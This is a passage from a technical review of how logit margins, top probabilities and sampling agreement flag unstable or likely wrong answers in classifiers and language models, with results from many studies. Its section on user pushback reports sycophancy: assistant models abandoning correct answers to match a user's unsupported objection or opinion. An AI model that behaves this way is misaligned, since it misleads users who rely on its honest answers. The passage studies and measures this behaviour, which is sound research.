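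The shared part, which the margin discards, can also hold useful information, such as whether the list contains a right answer at all. In a search over scientific abstracts, the margin predicted whether the top result was relevant better than the raw score did, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.764. But when Jiang and colleagues removed some of the relevant abstracts, the margin was the worst of three scores at detecting when none remained. Renormalising probabilities over a fixed list of options discards the same information. A large margin on a medical question can mean only that one wrong diagnosis fits much better than the others.

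The accuracy figures for the disease ranker are uncertain because the patient records and disease profiles partly come from the same publications and the same curator. The figures above already exclude some of this overlap. Under a stricter control, overall accuracy fell to 5.2% and accuracy in the top 10% fell to 12.3%. The margin also grew with the number of recorded findings. None of the 217 patients with one or two findings had a large enough margin for endorsement, although the ranker was nearly as accurate for them as for patients with eight to eleven.

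### Tests on classifiers and language models

Liang and colleagues compared scores on ordinary classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. They measured the area under the curve of residual error against coverage. This area is in effect the average residual error over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

| Test set | Logit margin | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 categories | 2.39% | 3.38% | 4.04% |
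| The same, plus corrupted images and unknown categories | 5.43% | 6.56% | 7.61% |
| Amazon reviews, 5 ratings | 12.5% | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| The same, plus reviews by other users | 14.2% | 14.0% | 13.8% |

The logit margin was clearly best on images, especially among the most confident predictions. Its residual error on ordinary photographs, averaged over coverage levels up to 10%, was 0.16%, compared with 3.20% for top probability. On review text, the order reversed, but the differences were small.

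Heng and Soh offer a theory of when each score should work. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for an input x is the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c(x) is how common such an input is among the questions the model gets right and p_w(x) is how common it is among those it gets wrong. For any share of right answers withheld, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong answers. Any score that ranks answers in the same order is equally good.

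Nobody knows the true ratio, but by Bayes' rule it equals the odds that the answer is right, multiplied by a constant. If the top probability is calibrated, those odds are p_1/(1 − p_1), which rise with p_1, so top probability is optimal. If the third and later candidates together have much less probability than the runner-up, then 1 − p_1 is close to p_2. The odds are then close to p_1/p_2, which is e raised to the logit margin, so the logit margin is nearly optimal too. This condition holds in the two-way split, where the later candidates total 0.02 and the runner-up has 0.48, but not in the scattered case, where they total 0.33 and the runner-up has 0.17.

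Calibration often fails in practice, and Heng and Soh argue that this is why the logit margin does better on images. With a model that matches images to text labels, the average residual error on ImageNet was 4.83% for the logit margin and 9.08% for top probability. On Amazon reviews, top probability again did slightly better, with an error of 12.2% compared with 12.4% for the logit margin. Liang and colleagues had used the same dataset and training method, so the second review result adds little independent evidence. Heng and Soh leave large language models to future work.

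A direct comparison on a language model found almost no difference. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge. They used conformal risk control, a method that sets a threshold from labelled examples so as to keep residual error under a chosen limit, here 10%. The results are averages over 500 random splits of the questions:

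| Score | Coverage | Residual error | Splits with error over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the chosen option | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Top-two margin | 84.1% | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| Token entropy | 85.0% | 7.1% | 10.0% |

The likelihood score is the negative logarithm of the top probability, so both rank answers the same way. Salem and colleagues conclude that the choice among such scores is not critical, and moving a threshold to another dataset changed coverage far more than changing the score did. They tested one small model, which answered 87.4% of the questions correctly. Two scores with equal coverage can also disagree about individual questions, since each can accept a different 84% of the answers.

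### When the choice of score matters

Entropy, top share and vote margin can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all the samples for each question agree. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, sampled several answers to each question and measured the entropy over their meanings. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, many right answers and many wrong ones had an entropy of zero. Their samples all agreed, so the top share and the vote margin would both be 1 for these answers too.

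The model's accuracy also limits how many of the accepted answers can be correct. If the model answers a share p of all questions correctly and the system accepts a share c of its answers, at most p/c of the accepted answers can be correct. Jiang and colleagues tested eight small language models that named the right ultra-rare disease at most 4.6% of the time. Even if the system used a perfect confidence score and accepted only 10% of their answers, at most 46% of the accepted answers would be correct.

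The choice of measure matters most when there are several plausible candidates and top probabilities are low, as on a ten-option exam or a long list of diagnoses. It then depends on what the flag is for, because the margin is more directly linked to flips but a calibrated top probability is a better guide to errors. If the probabilities are badly scaled, the logit margin may be better for errors too, as it was on images.

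The scores alone can't show which of them will work better. Jiang and colleagues prove this with a simple construction in which the top score and the margin vary independently. In one case, the answer is right exactly when the margin is above its midpoint. In another, it is right exactly when the top score is above its midpoint. The scores and the overall accuracy are the same in both cases, but accepting the top half of answers by margin gives 100% accuracy in the first and 50% in the second. To choose a score, an engineer needs a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, or tested for flips if the goal is to predict flips. An engineer who has logged the option probabilities can compare all the scores on that sample without querying the model again.

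## Flagging answers that change under perturbation

Whether a perturbation flips an answer depends on the margin and on how much the perturbation moves the logits. The model's original output shows only the margin, so the margin predicts flips well for some perturbations and badly for others.

### The flip condition

Suppose a model originally chooses candidate t, with logit z_t, and a rival j has the lower logit z_j. A perturbation changes these logits by d_t and d_j. The rival overtakes the original answer when

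d_j − d_t > z_t − z_j

The left side is how much the rival gains on the top candidate, and the right side is the rival's original deficit. The answer flips if any rival gains more than its own deficit. The logit margin is the smallest of these deficits, so it is the least that any rival has to gain to flip the answer.

The rival that overtakes need not be the runner-up. In this invented example, a perturbation changes the four logits used earlier:

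| Option | Original logit | Deficit | Change | Gain on A | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.219 | – | −0.30 | – | 1.919 |
| B | 2.104 | 0.115 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 1.704 |
| C | 0.470 | 1.749 | +1.60 | 1.90 | 2.070 |
| D | 0 | 2.219 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

B trailed the top answer by only 0.115 but fell further behind. C gained 1.90, more than its deficit of 1.749, and became the new answer. Two questions with the same margin can also differ in how likely their answers are to change. If five options each trail by 0.115, any of them can overtake the top answer, whereas in the table only B is that close.

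### Two bounds that rule out a flip

Suppose a perturbation moves no logit by more than e. The margin between the top candidate and another candidate shrinks most when the top logit falls by e and the other rises by e, a total of 2e. An answer with a logit margin above 2e therefore can't change. For the margin of 0.115, the answer can't change if e is below 0.0575.

The other bound uses the Euclidean size of the whole change, ‖d‖, which is the square root of d_1² + d_2² + … + d_K². A rival's gain is at most |d_j| + |d_t|. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between them is (a − b)², which can't be negative. It follows that

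gain ≤ √2 × √(d_j² + d_t²) ≤ √2 × ‖d‖

A perturbation that changes the logits by a vector d can't flip an answer whose logit margin exceeds √2 × ‖d‖. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove this bound in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* and show that no constant smaller than √2 would work. If the top candidate's logit falls and one rival's rises by the same amount, while the other logits stay fixed, the rival gains exactly √2 × ‖d‖ on the top candidate.

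Either bound can be the tighter one. If only one of the four logits moves by 0.05, the first bound requires a margin above 0.10 and the second a margin above 0.071. If all four move by 0.05, the first still requires 0.10, but the second requires 0.141. Both bounds require a larger margin than necessary when all the logits shift together. For example, adding 5 to every logit makes e equal to 5 but leaves the margin unchanged. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before applying either bound removes this shared shift.

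Measuring e and ‖d‖ requires running the perturbed question, and by then an engineer can already see whether the answer flipped. The algebra guarantees that no answer above the bound flips, so checking this afterwards proves nothing about the model. Kalita and Singh treat that check only as a test of the code.

The size of the edit also doesn't give a usable value for e. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to images, including a small rotation, added noise and JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compression changed pixel values about half as much as brightening did, yet it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening.

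### A guarantee from a sample

A sample of perturbed inputs can support a weaker guarantee. For each input, the engineer runs all the perturbations, finds the largest Euclidean change in the logits, and multiplies it by √2. The engineer then sorts the n resulting values from smallest to largest. For an acceptable risk β, the cut-off is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 99 inputs and a risk of 5%, that is the 95th smallest value.

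A new input passes if its margin exceeds the cut-off. If it comes from the same population as the sample, its own value exceeds the cut-off at most 5% of the time, so the chance that it both passes and flips is at most 5%. The method needs no answer key, and once the cut-off is set, each new input needs only one run.

In 84 runs on image classifiers at the 5% level, Kalita and Singh found that on average 23.2% of images passed and 0.02% passed and then flipped, with a high of 0.3% in the worst run. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on a set with larger photographs. When they corrupted the CIFAR-10 images, under 1% passed, so the rule flagged almost all of them.

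The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits the share of all inputs that both pass and flip. If 23.2% of inputs pass, more than a fifth of those could flip without exceeding the 5% limit. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so it also applies to the option logits of a language model. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of perturbation in the sample, so a cut-off chosen using typos guarantees nothing about reordered options.

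### Misspelled questions in French

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* gives the most detailed breakdown of flips by margin. Its benchmark has 4,200 triplets, each with a French question, a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one. The edits drop apostrophes, remove accents or replace letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. Light editing changes 2.5% or 5% of the words, depending on the type of edit, and heavy editing changes about twice as many. The seven tasks range from rating reviews to mathematics. Two language models screened the triplets for changes of meaning, and human reviewers checked a random sample of 210.

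The researchers tested three Qwen3 and three Gemma 3 models on 3,360 of the triplets. The table gives the results for heavy editing. A "harmful flip" is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and the "lowest quarter" is the 25% of originally right answers with the smallest probability margins. The last two columns are calculated from the benchmark's counts and each model's original accuracy.

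| Model | Harmful flips | Share in lowest quarter | Flip rate, lowest quarter | Flip rate, other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 115 | 86.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 83.3% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 93.7% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 178 | 63.5% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 116 | 85.3% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90 | 86.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

For five of the six models, the lowest quarter by margin contained more than 80% of the harmful flips. The exception, Gemma 3 4B, was also the least accurate model. Under light editing, the share ranged from 72.9% to 96.9% and was higher than under heavy editing in five of the models. The flip condition predicts this, because larger shifts in the logits can overturn larger margins.

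A small margin doesn't mean that a flip is likely. Flagging the quarter of Qwen3-14B's answers with the smallest margins would catch 75 of its 90 harmful flips, but about 89% of the flagged answers would have stayed right. The AUROC of 0.869 in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* measures ranking, not how often flips occur.

The change in overall accuracy understates how many answers change. Heavy editing changed 4.9% of Qwen3-14B's answers, with 2.7% of all answers going from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. The other changes were between wrong options. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points because the corrections offset about half of the new errors.

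Running an automatic spelling tool on the heavily edited questions corrected 73 of Qwen3-14B's wrong answers, but it also made 47 of the model's right answers wrong.

### Temperature on edited questions

The researchers used the same benchmark to test whether a calibration made on clean text still works after the edits. For each model, they used 840 separate triplets to find the temperature that best fitted the model's probabilities to the right answers, doing this separately for the original, lightly edited and heavily edited questions. The three temperatures were close for every model. Qwen3-14B's was 1.222 on both the original and the heavily edited questions. The largest difference was for Gemma 3 12B, from 1.887 to 1.811.

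Applying the temperature fitted on clean questions to heavily edited ones reduced expected calibration error from 0.166 to 0.031 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.046 to 0.015 for Qwen3-32B. A team that has calibrated a model on clean questions may therefore not need to recalibrate it for misspelled ones, at least on the same mix of tasks.

Calibrating with a temperature does not stop answers from flipping, but it changes the probability margins, so a threshold on them has to be reset afterwards. With two candidates, a logit margin of 2 is a probability margin of 0.76 at temperature 1 and 0.40 at Gemma 3 27B's fitted temperature of 2.375. An unchanged threshold would therefore flag more answers, even though none had become less stable.

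### Comparisons in reverse order

Many developers use one language model to judge which of two responses from other models is better. Swapping the order of the two responses is a perturbation that shouldn't change the verdict. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this swap in *JEV-as-a-Judge* on JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each verdict but no explanation.

JEV judged 1,850 pairs of responses in both orders and chose a different response after the swap on 95 of them (5.1%). Only 3 of those 95 reversals had a top probability of 0.9 or more, which is a probability margin of at least 0.8 when there are two possible verdicts. Flagging every verdict with a margin below 0.8 would have flagged the other 92.

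Errors were harder to catch than reversals. Between 12% and 21% of JEV's wrong preferences, depending on the benchmark, had a top probability of at least 0.9, so the same threshold would have missed a much larger share of them. The AUROC for errors was 0.84 when the two responses matched in style and 0.76 when the worse one had the more elaborate style. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't change their style, so a judge that prefers elaborate writing can make the same mistake both times.

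Li and colleagues also used JEV's confidence across the two orders to decide which pairs to send to GPT-6, a much more expensive judge. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent GPT-6 31% of 1,610 new pairs. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. It sent 25% of the pairs for ordinary preferences and 65% of those for a harder benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

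### Differences in numerical precision

A model's answer can change even when the question stays the same. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, round them differently. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in both formats, always taking the most probable token. Across six models and three mathematics and programming benchmarks, the two runs produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts.

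These differences began where the top two tokens were nearly tied. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts produced different text. At the first token where the two versions differed, the median logit margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16. For comparable prompts whose text stayed the same, the median was 5.9. Du and colleagues estimate that the change of format moved each logit by about 0.026, so two typical changes in opposite directions would close a gap of only about 0.052.

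One changed token can change the rest of a response. On mathematics problems, a Qwen model's final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right for 19% of prompts. In other tasks, most of the differences did not matter. When the same model wrote programs, the pass-or-fail test results matched 97.6% of the time, although only 26.2% of the texts were identical.

A margin measured at the answer token can miss this kind of instability, because the near-tie may occur much earlier in the reasoning. The vote margin is more likely to detect it.

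Du and colleagues reduced the problem by recomputing the final logits in 32-bit precision whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of tokens. On one type of graphics processor, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared when the processor handled eight or more prompts at once, because rounding in the earlier layers then dominated.

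When the answer is a single letter, requiring a minimum margin is a simple precaution. *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, which reports experiments that swap a model's internal activations, used a probability margin of 0.10 for this reason. With two candidates, that is a logit margin of 0.20, almost four times the gap that two typical rounding changes would close.

### Shifts in one direction

Typos and rounding push different answers in different directions. Other perturbations consistently push towards one answer, and the margin is then an inaccurate measure of the risk that the answer will change, because it doesn't show which answer is ahead.

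Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, gave models an image and a yes-or-no question about it, then added an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They used a signed margin, m, equal to the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive m means that the model answers "yes". With the extra text, the new margin was approximately

a × m + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object is in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The line with these values accounted for 90% of the variation in the new margins. The main results list fitted values for two models on four benchmarks each. In all eight cases, a was between 0.48 and 0.62 and b was negative.

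The effect is easy to follow with round numbers. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −1.2. The new margin is zero when m = 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so every "yes" with a margin below 1.5 becomes a "no":

| Original answer | Original m | New m | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, narrow | 0.2 | −1.04 | No |
| Yes, fairly firm | 1.4 | −0.08 | No |
| Yes, firmer | 2.0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| No, narrow | −0.2 | −1.36 | No |
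| No, very firm | −8.0 | −7.60 | No |

At m = 1.5 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.82, so fairly confident "yes" answers flip. The narrow "no" becomes much safer, as its margin grows from 0.2 to 1.36. A flag that ignores the margin's sign treats the narrow "yes" and the narrow "no" as equally fragile. A better flag for this perturbation would mark every "yes" with a margin below 1.5 and leave every "no" unmarked.

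Wang and colleagues suggest that the straight line comes from the transformer's attention, which gives each piece of the input a share of a fixed total. Adding text therefore reduces the share left for the image and question. If the original input keeps a share a, the new margin is roughly a times the old margin plus (1 − a) times the margin that the new text would produce alone. In the example, a is 0.8, so the text alone would have a margin of −1.2/0.2 = −6. Every answer's margin moves a fifth of the way towards −6, so a "no" loses margin only if its margin was below −6 to begin with.

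When the prompt described the irrelevant text as a possible caption, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on one benchmark. Its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points, so nearly every change was from "yes" to "no". Without that description, the model changed only 4.3% of its answers.

The direction of the change can vary. On another benchmark, LLaVA answered "yes" slightly more often after the text was added, although its fitted line allows only flips to "no". The line is approximate, and answers near the boundary can deviate from it. An engineer can estimate a and b by running a sample of questions with and without the extra text, but the estimates apply only to that model, task and kind of text.

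### Pushback from users

A user's unsupported opinion doesn't change the right answer either, but models often change their answers to match it, which researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) splits this effect into a gap and a push. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the option the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap.

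For the model to switch to the option a user suggests, the suggestion must raise that option's logit, relative to the current answer's, by at least the gap between them. If the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.46, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.05, and the user suggests D, the gap is ln(0.46/0.05), or about 2.22. The logit margin is only 0.115 because it compares A with B, so it greatly understates the change needed for D. A change as large as the gap isn't always enough, because the answer may move to a third option instead.

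The split shows why a flip rate alone can mislead. A model might flip less than another because suggestions barely change its probabilities, or because it started with larger gaps. Yao and colleagues therefore sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by gap and compared the effects of suggestions within each fifth. They tested 13 versions of open models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

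A claim placed before the question influenced every model, and a professor's claim swayed even the text predictors without assistant training more than an unreliable person's did. When the user instead replied after the answer, saying only that it seemed wrong, the text predictors mostly kept their answers, while every assistant version gave up right answers more often than the text predictor it came from, at every level of certainty.

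When a user objected and named another option, most assistant models changed answers with large margins about as often as answers with small ones. The margin can't flag these changes because the objection shifts the probabilities enough to overcome even large margins. A threshold that works for typos could therefore fail completely when a user objects.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports a less extreme pattern. Its method, SycoLens, replays a conversation with and without a user's objection, then subtracts the flip rate without the objection to remove changes that would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models, mostly on 240 short moral stories in which the model had to say whether an action was wrong.

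A model's uncertainty, measured by sampling 21 answers to each story, was a strong warning sign that it would change its answer when a user disagreed. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the added flip rate was 39.7 percentage points higher on stories where at least four of the 21 answers were in the minority than on stories where all 21 agreed.

The unanimous stories still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most, because there were so many. For example, the added flip rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was 91.7 percentage points on ten uncertain stories, 17.5 on the unanimous ones and 25.5 overall, or about 61 extra flips across the 240 stories. The number of unanimous stories ranged from 175 to 223 between models. Even with 175, the 17.5-point rate would give about 31 extra flips, half of Sonnet 5's total.

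An answer counts as certain here if 21 samples match. The other answer could still have a 13% chance, so some of these flips may have come from moderately uncertain answers.

The wording of the objection also mattered. GPT-5 mini's added flip rate was 38.1 points when the user stated an opposing opinion and 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer without stating an opinion of their own. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the opinion had the smaller effect, at 13.1 points compared with 21.7 for the dispute. A model's added flip rate under one kind of objection is therefore a poor guide to its rate under another.

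### When to run the perturbation

Running a perturbed question shows whether the answer changes under that perturbation, but engineers often hope it will also show whether the original answer is right. Kalita and Singh tested how much such runs add on image classifiers, using the same six mild changes. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how little the top probability moves.

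On clean images, the score was worse at detecting wrong predictions than the model's original output. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.876 for top probability. The share of perturbations that left the label unchanged had an AUROC of only 0.700 when used alone. The extra runs took 8 to 15 times as long.

Kalita and Singh explain this by arguing that if right and wrong predictions with the same original logits tend to change by the same amounts, those changes can't help tell them apart. To test this, they grouped images with similar margins and checked whether the size of the change separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.515, close to chance. The predictions that flipped mostly had small margins, which were already visible in the original output.

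The runs added more when the original input was already distorted. On photographs with heavy noise, the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful change, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterward probably depended on the noise. But most of the gain from combining consistency with confidence disappeared unless the combined score was fitted on labelled examples of similar noise.

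The difference was larger for images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the model. Such attacks make the model very confident in the wrong label. At the weakest attack strength, the consistency score separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while top probability had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then only 6% to 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction.

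Stability can also be misleading. On a set of retinal scans, one model kept the same label under 91.3% of the changes but was right only 62.9% of the time. It recognised 12% of the scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers for these scans were as stable as its other predictions. This was partly because the test set had a different mix of diagnoses from the training set.

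Averaging the outputs of perturbed runs may detect errors better than counting how often the answer changes. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over shifted and mirrored copies of an image had an AUROC of 0.939 for detecting errors, compared with 0.920 for the top probability on the original image and 0.904 for the consistency score. For another group of 13 models, averaging made no difference. These results come from images, so an engineer would need to test whether averaging over rewordings also helps a language model.

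The margin can reduce the number of extra runs needed to find flips. Testing six perturbations on every question takes seven queries per question, while testing them only on the quarter with the smallest margins takes 2.5 on average. That quarter would contain most of the flips caused by typos, but testing only that quarter could miss about half or more of the effect of user pushback, so the engineer should also test a random sample of the answers with large margins.

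## Flagging answers that are likely wrong

An answer can be stable and wrong, or unstable and right, so even a flag that predicted every flip would miss many errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and someone checks each answer against the key and then checks whether rewording the question changes it:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Unstable | 120 | 80 | 200 |
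| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

A perfect instability flag marks exactly the 200 unstable answers. Of these, 80 (40%) are wrong, more than double the overall error rate of 18%. But the flag catches only 80 of the 180 errors (44%). Withholding the flagged answers also removes 120 correct ones and leaves 100 errors among the remaining 800 answers (12.5%). If all unstable answers get one score, all stable answers get another, and ties count as half, the flag's AUROC is 1 for predicting flips but only 0.65 for predicting errors.

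The margin can flag errors better than this because it also varies among stable answers. If the 100 stable errors tend to have smaller margins than the 700 stable right answers, a higher threshold will flag some of them. Whether their margins are smaller depends on what caused the errors.

### What puts an answer in each cell

Most stable right answers concern facts that the training text repeats often and consistently. Stable errors can arise in the same way. If hundreds of web pages repeat a misconception or an outdated drug dose, the model learns it as firmly as it would learn a right answer. A model can also make the same reasoning mistake every time, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue when it calculates growth. If the answer key is wrong, a stable right answer will look like a stable error.

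An answer can be unstable for at least three reasons. The relevant fact may have appeared only a few times in the training data, so the right answer might have a probability of 0.46 and the runner-up 0.41, and a typo can reverse their order. The question may have two defensible answers, such as two acceptable treatments when the answer key lists only one. The model may also be guessing.

These sources produce errors at very different rates. The 200 unstable answers in the table could consist of 80 weakly held facts, 40 answers to questions with two defensible answers, and 80 guesses among four options. All 80 weakly held facts are right, half of the 40 defensible answers match the key, and a quarter of the guesses are right by luck. That gives 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 right answers and 20 + 60 = 80 wrong ones. The margin is small in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A reviewer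 will confirm the weakly held facts, correct most of the guesses, and find nothing to correct in the defensible answers.

### The same table for real models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured these four cells for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets came from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, consists of calculations from company reports. They altered the questions in ten ways, including rewording, translation and new option orders, with three variants of each. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. An answer counts as stable here if it scored at least 0.8.

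In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used repeated sampling instead of altered questions. Three smaller models each answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, and an answer counted as stable if eight further samples all matched it.

| Answers from | Stable, right | Stable, wrong | Unstable, right | Unstable, wrong | Share of errors that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 10% | 12% | 8% | 56% |
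| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 13% |

For GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, flagging the unstable answers would withhold 10% of all answers and reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. This is useful, but most of the errors would still get through. A stricter cut-off hardly helps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required consistency from 0.8 to 1, the share of all answers that were stable but wrong fell only from 5.24% to 5.05%.

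The two models also shared about 3.5 times as many stable errors as they would if their mistakes were independent, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. Some of the overlap could arise because the same questions are hard for both models, and some could come from mistakes in the answer key.

The 1,213 stable errors come from far fewer distinct questions, because each question appears once for every kind of change. One of the ten kinds of change negates the question, which alters the right answer, so it isn't a perturbation in the sense used for flips.

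In Wang's results, the pattern varies widely between models. Flagging the unstable answers would catch 87% of Llama's errors but withhold 65% of its answers. For Qwen, it would catch only 38% of the errors and withhold 17% of the answers. Qwen was the most accurate of the three models and also had the most stable errors. Some of these stable errors may be grading mistakes, since Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the grades are wrong.

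Anyone who plans to use stability as a sign of correctness can fill in these four cells for their own model and domain from a small labelled sample, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### Top probability as a detector of errors

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) provides the basic evidence that token probabilities can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. The researchers tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks with two prompts, for a total of almost 600,000 queries. The models answered without written reasoning. For each reply, the researchers recorded the probability and raw logit of the token that gave the option letter.

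Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. But the top probability still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this difference was clearer in more accurate models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for errors, top probability | AUROC for errors, top logit |
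|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | Not available |

Across all 14 models, accuracy and the AUROC of the top probability correlated at 0.83. The raw top logit usually did worse, probably because it still includes shifts shared by all candidates.

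AUROC also varied by benchmark. It averaged only 0.579 on WinoGrande, which tests who or what an ambiguous sentence refers to, and 0.678 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The models' average accuracy on the two was almost the same, so an engineer can't use a model's accuracy on a task to predict how well its probabilities will detect errors there.

Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 or 2. They chose each model's threshold for abstaining from 20 random labelled questions, which worked almost as well as using half of all the questions. Using only ten questions gave much worse results.

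With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, abstaining on some questions raised Llama 3 70B's score from 35.2 to 46.5 points per 100 questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. With a penalty of 1, Llama 3 70B's score stayed at 56.8 and GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 73.3 to 73.6. An answer with probability q of being right earns q − c(1 − q) points on average, where c is the penalty. This is positive only if q exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 1/2 for a penalty of 1 and 2/3 for a penalty of 2. Accurate models give few answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, so they gain little by abstaining when the penalty is 1.

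These results are for top probability, not the margin. They probably also hold roughly for the margin on direct multiple-choice answers, because Salem and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on such questions. The models tested are now old.

### One pass or repeated sampling

Gabriel and Wang compared first-token confidence (their entropy score from a single pass) with agreement among sampled answers. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions.

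First-token confidence detected errors with a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples and 0.700 for asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically clear in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, but it needed only one pass, which took roughly one eleventh as much computation to generate. Adding the agreement score to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average.

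Sampling error may be part of the explanation. The share of ten samples that begin with the same word as the original answer had an AUROC of 0.752. This share is a rough estimate of that word's probability, which the first-token probabilities give exactly.

First-token confidence helps flag wrong answers only if the first token begins the answer. If it begins a chain of reasoning instead, a large margin reflects a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that made models start their reasoning with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. The most probable token was between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, but accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points between them.

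Agreement among sampled answers is still useful when an interface hides the probabilities. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI and two Anthropic models answer each of 130 prompts five times, then used the entropy of the answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini and 0.643 for GPT-4o.

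GPT-4o made so few errors that its AUROC is very uncertain, with a range of 0.514 to 0.768. The AUROC also depended on the task. It was 0.963 when the model had to follow a formatting rule but only 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. Arana and colleagues note that with five samples, most of the information lies in whether the answers all agree.

### Confident errors and the limit they set

Every score based on a model's doubt is less reliable for detecting confident errors. Wang found that scores available from a model's output, such as token log-probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer, were much worse at detecting errors when all eight sampled answers agreed. In those cases, the best of these scores had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.63. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations did better.

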